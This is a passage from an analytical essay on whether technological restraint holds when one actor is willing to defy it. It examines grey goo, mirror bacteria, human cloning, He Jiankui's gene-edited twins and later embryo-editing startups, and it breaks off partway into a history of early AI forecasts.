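A first large deployment would strongly support the premise if one country went ahead alone, over serious objections, and kept going. Continuing would be harder than starting. A country can prove it has a bomb with one successful test, but cooling the planet takes years of flights that other governments could try to stop. If a smaller country began spraying and then gave in to sanctions, that would count against the premise. A deployment by a broad coalition would show that people eventually used a capability they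 had imagined decades earlier, but it would be weak evidence of whether one willing country is enough.

The lack of solar geoengineering so far is weaker evidence than the trillions of dollars at stake suggest, because no large country has yet had an urgent reason to use it. It would be much stronger evidence if warming became a disaster for the United States or China, tested aircraft were available, and both countries still held back for decades.

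## Self-replicating nanomachines and mirror bacteria

A machine or organism that copies itself might keep spreading after its makers wanted it to stop, whereas most of the particles released to cool the planet would be gone within a year or two after the flights stopped. Scientists and engineers have described two such dangers before anyone could create them. Molecular assemblers would be machines that build things, including more assemblers, molecule by molecule. Mirror bacteria would be microbes made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. Neither exists as of October 2026, for quite different reasons.

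### Assemblers and grey goo

Chemists normally mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to bring the right parts together. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. According to the summary of the book in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), these machines, called assemblers, would build anything with perfect precision and no pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. A single assembler would be so small that it could make very little, but it could also build more assemblers.

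Their ability to copy themselves also made the machines frightening. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem. The machines could spread so quickly because their number would double with each round of copying. Suppose that a machine weighs as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and copies itself once an hour. After a hundred hours its descendants would weigh more than a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. Real bacteria can double faster than that, but they soon run out of food or get eaten. Grey goo therefore requires self-copying machines that can outcompete living things for energy and materials.

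Baum reports that Drexler thought assemblers were inevitable and wanted society to prepare for them. Drexler argued that because assemblers could be abused, the United States and its allies had to research them vigorously. He also proposed a shield of nanomachines to protect the living world from dangerous replicators. His position applies the genie argument in practice, since it holds that if somebody will build the machines anyway, responsible people should build them first.

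Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He wrote that he had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but that physicists had then persuaded him nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". He expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable within the decade and to draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology.

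Joy worried about who would be able to use such machines. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough for nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics. A machine that copies itself can also become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought Drexler's shield would be as dangerous as the machines it was meant to stop, because it might attack the living world. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

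Joy wrote of the "nuclear genie" and accepted that ideas, once out, cannot go back in the box. But he rejected the genie argument because he believed people could still decline to develop a technology that did not yet exist. His example of successful relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against them. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas had alarmed Joy, answered that the developments were inevitable. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than relinquishment.

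### Whether an assembler could work

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought the argument was about a machine that could not be built. Drexler's book had started his interest in nanotechnology. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley argued that a machine controlling every atom in a chemical reaction would need many tiny fingers. Since the fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they picked up.

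Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so a machine only has to put whole molecules in the right place. He pointed out that enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells.

When the two men debated in print in December 2003, Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He said that enzymes work in water, and that water-based machinery cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler's machines were dry, he argued, they would depend on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that they would be dry and would resemble a factory, with computers, conveyors and moving arms. He said that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules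 together does produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that getting the right one requires something very much like an enzyme.

Smalley was right about fingers, but Drexler had not proposed using them. Smalley's objection about dry chemistry was stronger, and Drexler answered it with calculations instead of a working example. Living cells prove that self-replicating molecular machinery is physically possible, but not that dry machinery could copy itself. In 2003 nobody had a method for building assemblers, which was a reason to doubt that they were feasible but not that they were physically possible. Smalley nevertheless treated Drexler's lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work.

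Both men also had interests to protect. Smalley feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of stories about dangerous nanobots, and he complained that Drexler had "scared our children". Drexler wanted the government to take his programme seriously.

The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, addressed part of the question in *A Matter of Size* (2006), at the request of Congress. Congress had asked only whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves as they do in a growing crystal, could be used in manufacturing. The council's committee, which held a workshop of experts in February 2005, concluded that it could be used for simple materials and devices but was unlikely to work for complicated ones, because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting mistakes.

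The chance of building an object without mistakes falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If each part has a chance *e* of going wrong, an object with *N* parts comes out perfect with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. With an error rate of one in a million, an object with a million parts has about a 37% chance of being perfect, while one with ten million parts has a chance of about one in 22,000.

Drexler's factories were supposed to avoid this by controlling every step, so the committee examined them too. It noted that laboratories could already do a little chemistry at chosen spots. Australian researchers had placed single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal in 2004, but such work was slow and very difficult. The committee found no experiments demonstrating many of the key ideas behind the factories, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the factories' speed, error rates or efficiency.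 Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it, and the committee said that Drexler's arguments did not yet amount to a research plan.

The committee compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Careful theory about machines that nobody can build yet has a mixed record, so the committee's refusal to predict seems right.

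### Why nobody built one

The doubts about feasibility would have mattered less if a government had funded a serious attempt. The United States set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and by 2005 eleven agencies were spending about $1.1 billion a year under it on materials, small devices, instruments, laboratories and basic science. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described American policy as excluding molecular assembly. Yet The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's vision in mind rather than stain-free clothing. If so, his idea helped raise money for research that had little to do with it.

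Assemblers also lacked a series of products that could pay for the next stage of work. A chip with somewhat smaller transistors is a better chip, so manufacturers can sell each generation to pay for the next, whereas a partly working assembler makes nothing anybody wants to buy. Drexler himself told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects could not reach the goal, which needed a planned effort in several stages to develop parts that work together. Joy had expected molecular electronics to provide the early profits, but ordinary silicon chips kept improving and molecular circuits never became a large industry.

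By 2004 Drexler also no longer thought that manufacturing required free-living replicators. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a factory could make its products without containing any part that could copy itself independently. In the abstract of their paper, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, they say that such equipment need not move about, feed on natural resources or evolve, and that a machine able to do all three would be harder to design and no more useful. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, compared the factory to a desktop printer and called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He still held that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he was now more worried about deliberate uses of powerful manufacturing.

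The change of view suited Drexler, since fear of grey goo had made his research hard to fund, but the reasoning is good. It implies that there is no commercial motive for building a dangerous replicator. Somebody who wants to cause harm would still have a motive, but would face a very difficult engineering problem without the help of an industry working on the same thing.

Almost none of this was due to restraint. Governments did not adopt Joy's proposal, and nobody had to give up a machine they knew how to make. Fear may have had some indirect effect, because researchers who wanted to keep their funding had a reason to dismiss assemblers. Drexler complained that such denials had hindered research. But a feasible assembler with obvious military uses would probably have attracted money despite the bad publicity. Drexler had warned that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount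 to unilateral disarmament, but no government seems to have been convinced enough to start a large programme.

People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes cite grey goo as an earlier technological fear that came to nothing. The comparison supports some caution about predicted dates. Joy was a distinguished engineer, but the twenty years he forecast ended in 2020 without an assembler or anything close to one. He had relied on a promising result in a neighbouring field and on untested theories. An AI forecast made on similar grounds deserves the same doubt.

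The comparison does not show that advanced AI would be safe. Grey goo never appeared because nobody built the machines, so nobody learned what they would have done. The equivalent prediction for AI is that nobody will build very capable systems, but the obstacles that stopped assemblers give little reason to expect that. AI companies already have working systems, and they sell each generation while developing the next. Joy's essay also said that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, a date that has not passed. Grey goo is also only one case, which sceptics remember because it never appeared, and someone arguing the opposite could cite the atomic bomb.

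### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, building proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" components. Biological molecules must fit together, and a molecule of the wrong form often won't. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot use as food.

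A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules the other way round. Natural bacteria could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once. Some scientists hoped to make one in a laboratory, out of curiosity and because it might be useful. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, argued that nobody should make one.

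The immune systems of people, animals and plants detect and attack bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to harm mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many environments and cause widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but the researchers saw no way to use them throughout the living world and expected the damage to be irreversible.

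The scientists who issued the warning described their analysis as uncertain, and most of them had been sceptical at first. Nobody has observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might help it avoid immune defences but also make it worse at some of the things bacteria do to infect cells. Making one would be the obvious way to settle the question, but the warning is meant to prevent that. Researchers can study how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, but this only partly shows what a living organism would do. The case for caution therefore rests, perhaps permanently, on the size of the possible loss.

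Grey goo and mirror bacteria would both copy themselves, and existing life might not be able to resist either. The warning about mirror bacteria has a firmer basis because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves, survive outdoors and cause disease. The scientists had to ask only what would change if the molecules were reversed, whereas Drexler had to imagine an entirely new kind of machine that could compete with living things.

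Adamala and colleagues estimated that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. Two of them gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Straits Times column says related research has since advanced and the time left may be shorter than it seemed. It also cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argued in January 2026 that an AI model more powerful than any then available could shorten the wait considerably. These people are close to the subject, but they have no track record that shows how well they can predict the date of a breakthrough. Joy's estimate for assemblers also looked reasonable to well-informed people when he made it. If the scientists' estimates are also too early, the world has more time, but it would be much worse if they were too late.

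### Scientists who gave up their own goal

Adamala and colleagues included people who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research with that goal, even with safeguards built into the organism, and that funders say openly that they will not pay for it. This is very unusual. Szilard tried to keep the chain reaction secret in 1939 but wanted the Allies to have the bomb first, whereas Adamala and colleagues published their warning openly and wanted nobody to have the organism. They also suggested controls on some precursors, so that anyone who tried to make it would face several difficult and expensive stages.

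Scientists would lose much less by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up mirror-image molecules, which the authors want them to go on studying. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, which makes them promising as drugs. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A mirror bacterium might help make such molecules, but chemists can make them in other ways. The authors concluded that the limited benefits could not justify the risk. Still, a few researchers gave up an achievement that would have made them famous, when no law required them to.

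The article's announcement included plans for meetings in places including Manchester and Singapore to examine the findings. In 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-author, said that almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. No research group was known to be trying to create it. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. The same month, RAND, an American research organisation, published a strategy for preventing anyone in the world from creating mirror life.

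The Straits Times column, written by hosts of a meeting held in Singapore on 28 and 29 September, points out that there is no binding global ban and that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work. It also reports that scientists disagree about where to stop. Nearly all of them might oppose making the finished organism, but the research that leads towards it also produces useful drugs and knowledge. Stopping early would block valuable work, while a later limit would leave little left to do to make the organism. Von Neumann's complaint that nobody can separate the lions from the lambs applies here, but less fully than in most of his examples. The finished organism is distinct and has few uses of its own, so at least the last stage is easy to recognise.

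The pressures to build that the genie argument relies on are also unusually weak for mirror bacteria. Companies can make money from mirror molecules without making a mirror organism. A government would gain little from a weapon that might destroy its own crops and people. People might still make mirror bacteria out of curiosity, for the fame of being first, or to cause a catastrophe. If scientists hold back for decades, that will show that people can refuse a very dangerous technology with few benefits, but it won't show that they can refuse one that promises wealth or military power.

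So far, scientists have not held back in either case from something they could already do. Nobody made a serious effort to build assemblers, and scientists renounced mirror bacteria when they were still years from being able to make them. Their restraint will be tested once several laboratories have the knowledge and money to make mirror bacteria. General progress in biology will probably make this easier even if nobody works on mirror life directly, as Bostrom expects to happen with neglected capabilities. Adamala and colleagues recognise the problem and want governments to review the controls regularly as science advances.

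The one-actor premise is a serious concern here, because a single release might be enough to cause the harm. Scientists had broad norms against altering human embryos, but one researcher broke them. Making a mirror bacterium would take much more money, time and skilled help than that did, so colleagues, suppliers and funders would have more chances to notice and refuse. They will have fewer chances if the work becomes cheap enough for a small group to do alone.

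## Human cloning and gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke the norm against altering human embryos. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Scientists and governments had disapproved of human cloning at least as strongly, and for longer, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. If one willing and able actor is enough to defeat restraint, something must explain why no such actor has appeared for cloning.

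### Cloning after Dolly

To clone a mammal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, prompt the egg to divide and transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother. The egg has to reset the genes of a cell that had specialised as skin or some other tissue, and it usually does this poorly. In 1996, researchers in Scotland used this method to produce Dolly the sheep, the only lamb from 277 attempts. They announced her in February 1997.

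Several people then promised to clone a child. Richard Seed, an American physicist, said he wanted to open a cloning clinic for infertile couples. In 2001 the fertility specialists Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori said they expected to clone a baby within about two years. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religion that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, said a cloned girl called Eve had been born. A Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for her, but Clonaid never produced the child or allowed an independent DNA test.

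Law only partly explains why these promises failed. Congress debated bans for years after Dolly but passed none, according to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a mid-2010s survey of American cloning policy. Both parties proposed bills to ban the creation of cloned children, but they could not agree on whether to let scientists clone embryos for research. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to research review boards that cloning a person required its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. The FDA did nothing further, and more than half the states had no cloning law.

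The same disagreement defeated a proposed United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, the kind meant to produce a child. According to the UN's account of the final debate, Singapore's delegate said countries still unanimously agreed that it should be banned. But some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and others refused. In March 2005, after four years of talks, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. China and India voted against it even though both opposed reproductive cloning.

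Would-be cloners therefore had many countries to choose from. Center for Public Integrity's *dim chance for global cloning ban* reported that UNESCO counted only 21 countries with explicit bans during the talks. Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* has since put the number at about 46, less than a quarter of all countries. David Friedman had this situation in mind when he argued that a technology needs to be acceptable only somewhere. But a permissive country was of little use to would-be cloners who were unable to clone a human.

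### Medical risk and low demand

For years nobody could obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have done so in 2004, but the claim was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team succeeded in 2013 in Oregon, which had no law on cloning. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* (Lee, Lee et al., 2020) describes similar cells that a South Korean laboratory produced using frozen eggs. These scientists wanted cells for medicine and did not try to produce a child.

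Growing a cloned embryo for a few days is much easier than bringing a clone to birth. Mitalipov's team had also tried to clone a rhesus monkey, and in 2010 reported a pregnancy that ended after 81 days. According to the review *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*, Chinese researchers cloned the first two monkeys from body cells in 2018. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes transferring 325 cloned embryos into 65 surrogates to get five monkeys.

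That is one birth for every 65 embryos and 13 surrogates. If human cloning worked equally well, a laboratory would need about 29 surrogate mothers and 145 embryos for a 90% chance of a live birth. It would need even more eggs, since many never become embryos. Most of the women would have no baby, some would miscarry, and the child might be ill. Zavos claimed in 2009 to have transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women without a lasting pregnancy. Nobody verified this, but at the monkeys' success rate, 11 embryos would have had about a one in six chance of producing a birth.

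The method is improving slowly. In 2024 Chinese researchers reported in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* that they had produced a healthy cloned rhesus monkey by replacing the cloned embryo's placenta-forming cells with cells from an ordinary embryo. This suggests that faulty placentas cause many of the failures and that the obstacle can be partly overcome.

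Few people had much reason to accept such risks. Most infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated sperm or eggs. Since the early 1990s, doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, so many men with very low sperm counts can have genetic children without cloning. A cloned child would be a much younger twin of somebody already alive, which is not what most parents want. Animal cloning did become a business, because breeders and pet owners will pay for it and tolerate many failures.

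Medical researchers also found a substitute for human cloning. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells back into something like embryonic stem cells by adding four proteins, and researchers soon did the same with human cells. *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* explains that scientists had looked for such a method partly because human eggs are hard to obtain. Once they had it, most laboratories had little reason to master human cloning, so fewer people acquired the skill a rogue cloner would need.

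Medical risk probably did the most to prevent human cloning, because it put off competent doctors and possible customers. Low demand meant that nobody spent heavily to reduce the risk. Bans gave respectable clinics another reason to stay away, but they were too patchy to stop a determined and capable team. Cloning is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and it would hardly qualify for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, because it is hard to name anyone who could have expected to gain much from a cloned baby.

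Nobody is known to have been both willing and able to clone a person. Clonaid and Zavos were willing, but there is no good evidence that they could. Mitalipov's laboratory had much of the necessary skill but did not try. He Jiankui, by contrast, was both willing and able to break the norm against editing embryos.

### He Jiankui

Researchers turned CRISPR-Cas9 into a gene-editing tool in 2012. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and if the cut is in a gene, the cell's repair often disables that gene. Editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell in the body, including future eggs or sperm, so later generations may inherit it.

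In December 2015 American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. They supported laboratory research and wanted to revisit the question regularly. Many countries already had rules against the practice. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, 13 of which prohibited heritable changes. China's prohibition was a guideline, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* calls less enforceable than a law.

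He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. The twins had little to gain from this, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep fathers from passing on the virus. His edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people.

Chinese investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and evaded supervision. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he had other people take the participants' blood tests. Some American scientists knew of his plans, and a few advised him against them, but none warned the public. That is worrying for anyone who hopes that scientists would expose a colleague who tried to make mirror bacteria.

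In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The court confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born and said the men had pursued personal fame and profit.

Scientists widely condemned the announcement. A second summit opened in Hong Kong that same week, and its organisers called the risks of heritable editing too great for clinical trials at that time, but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, and in 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for one lasting ten years.

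Governments have also replaced guidelines with criminal law. China's revised criminal code covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. Japan's guidelines carried no penalties (JST, 2025), but in July 2026 its parliament passed a law with prison terms of up to ten years, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*.

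### Why only one norm broke

Editing an embryo was much easier than cloning a person in nearly every way that matters to a rule-breaker.

| | Cloning a person | Editing an embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Perhaps dozens of surrogates for one birth | Roughly that of IVF, plus cheap laboratory materials |
| Concealment | Difficult, because of the many eggs, surrogates and failed pregnancies | Easy, because the pregnancy resembles any other IVF pregnancy |
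| Able laboratories | Very few | Many, if a fertility clinic works with people who know CRISPR |
| Expected reward | Fame, but few customers | Fame, and perhaps a business in preventing disease |

He Jiankui's work needed few resources because he skipped the years of safety tests that a responsible programme would have required. He could combine two techniques that already worked, since laboratories around the world were using CRISPR and IVF was routine. Carelessness would not make human cloning much easier, because most cloned embryos would still fail.

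The number of laboratories able to do the work may matter most. Suppose, for illustration, that each one has a one in a thousand chance of defying the norm in any year. The chance of at least one breach within five years would then be about 5% with ten laboratories and more than 99% with a thousand. Nobody knows the true figures, but a norm that holds among a few specialists can still fail once thousands of people have the same skill, even if each of them is just as scrupulous.

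He Jiankui could hide the pregnancy, but he could not become famous for it without announcing it, and the announcement led to his arrest. A team that wanted only a healthy child would have no such reason to reveal itself, so the absence of other announced cases does not quite prove that there are none. Oversight can fail even when research is not secret. The Hindustan Times article *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death* reports that scientists in Shanghai left a child's death out of a published paper on non-heritable editing, and that an ethics committee had approved the trial on insufficient safety evidence.

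Another difference is that governments mostly rejected reproductive cloning outright, whereas many scientists rejected heritable editing only for the time being. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* found that most of the ethics statements published before He's announcement opposed it "at the current time". In 2017, the American national academies tentatively supported it under strict conditions. When a practice is rejected only for now, an ambitious researcher can decide that the time has come. This probably influenced He less than the ease of the work did, since he also ignored the academies' conditions.

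### One case and a common practice

He Jiankui's experiment supports the one-actor premise for the first use of a technology, since he and a small team created edited children against the advice of nearly everybody in his field. It gives little support to the larger claim that dangerous technologies come into general use. Almost eight years later, there are no other confirmed births from embryos edited in this way. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he does not seem to have gone ahead.

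IVF came into general use after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and more than ten million children have since been born through it. It spread because it met a need many couples had, worked well enough for them to recommend it, and became legal in most countries. One person willing to break the rules can create a first gene-edited baby, but the practice cannot become common without clinics, willing parents, and regulators who allow or ignore it.

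Whether it is enough to prevent widespread use of a technology, or necessary to prevent any use at all, depends on the harm people fear. If they fear a rich class of genetically enhanced people, three edited children do not create one, and a norm that keeps the practice rare is largely succeeding. If a single release could spread without limit, preventing widespread use is not enough.

### The new companies

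Investors have recently become interested in heritable editing. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio, in California, was raising money for technology intended to prevent disease or enhance desirable traits. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Cathy Tie co-founded a third company, Manhattan Genomics.

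Two of the three companies soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025. Tie said that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 over a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, and she started another company, Origin Genomics. None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

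In September 2026 Origin was testing its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie said she hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering trials with edited embryos. Most scientists still think pregnancies with edited embryos would be premature. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said Origin is giving people false hope and that a mistake could set back the whole field.

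However, the tools have improved. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and can cause an embryo to lose a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer form, changes a single letter without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing on human embryos and found fewer signs of chromosome damage. Both also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA, and embryos in which only some cells carried the edit. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that Dieter Egli, who led one of the studies, and his colleagues wrote that clinical use "remains premature".

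Demand for embryo editing is limited because parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. A parent with one copy of a harmful dominant mutation passes it to half the embryos on average, so with five embryos there is about a 97% chance that at least one is free of it. But a healthy embryo does not guarantee a baby. Nicole Ezra, who has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer, told NPR that several rounds of IVF had produced only one embryo without the mutation, and that she lost the pregnancy. She and her husband have invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos for research. Editing would give couples like them more usable embryos, but such couples are a much smaller market than Tie's figure of hundreds of millions of people with genetic diseases suggests. Enhancement could attract many more customers, though Tie says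 she has no interest in it.

According to Hunt, 70 countries prohibit heritable editing, which leaves many that do not. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, told NPR she fears that parents will travel to clinics in places with looser rules. Writing in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). A clinic abroad could spread the practice without any change in American law, but it would need paying parents who trusted the procedure. If regulators instead approved editing for a few severe diseases after long safety tests, they would end the restraint on roughly the terms the 2015 summit set.

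## Machine intelligence: seventy years of predictions

Researchers did not have to break any norm to work on artificial intelligence. Governments and companies paid for the research, and its pioneers openly said that they wanted machines to do whatever a human mind can do. Some of them expected to succeed by about 1980. They were wrong by decades, and for long periods most of their colleagues stopped talking about the goal. Since about 2020, however, AI systems have gained several abilities years before specialists expected them. This history gives reason to doubt both claims that a technology is imminent and the conclusion, drawn from failed forecasts, that it will never come.

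### The first forecasts

Artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which suggested that ten men spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. It conjectured that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal promised a "significant advance" on at least one part of the problem, though critics sometimes treat it as a promise to solve the whole problem in one summer. It also said that computers might be too slow and small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

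Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, gave firmer dates in a 1957 talk. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his evidence, which included computers that designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed music. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, a generous judgment given that the dates were part of the predictions.

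Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed many old predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep a job that machines could also do if the machines are worth more elsewhere. Simon's expectation therefore does not weaken his technical claim much.

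Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal with three others, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter, who misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald", had invented quotations.

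I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1962 he guessed that machines would begin an "explosive development in science" in 1978. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and thought one would more likely than not be built before 2000. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had guessed in 1962.

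| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Still false, most obviously for manual work |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine probably exists | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI is substantially solved | "Within a generation" | Missed on any ordinary reading |

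These famous forecasts give a distorted picture of what the field believed. Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI gave no timescale for human-level machines, so people who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show adult human intelligence. About 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right on most definitions, since machines had not reached that level by 2022. The comparison is a little unfair to Simon and Good, because by 1972 researchers had seen another decade of disappointing results.

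### Why it took so long

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His survey and several replies make up the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). He found that most researchers admitted they were disappointed. Machine translation had consumed enormous sums with little useful result, handwriting recognition looked out of reach, and robots needed a lot of computer time to tell simple objects apart. Yet respected scientists still wrote to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000.

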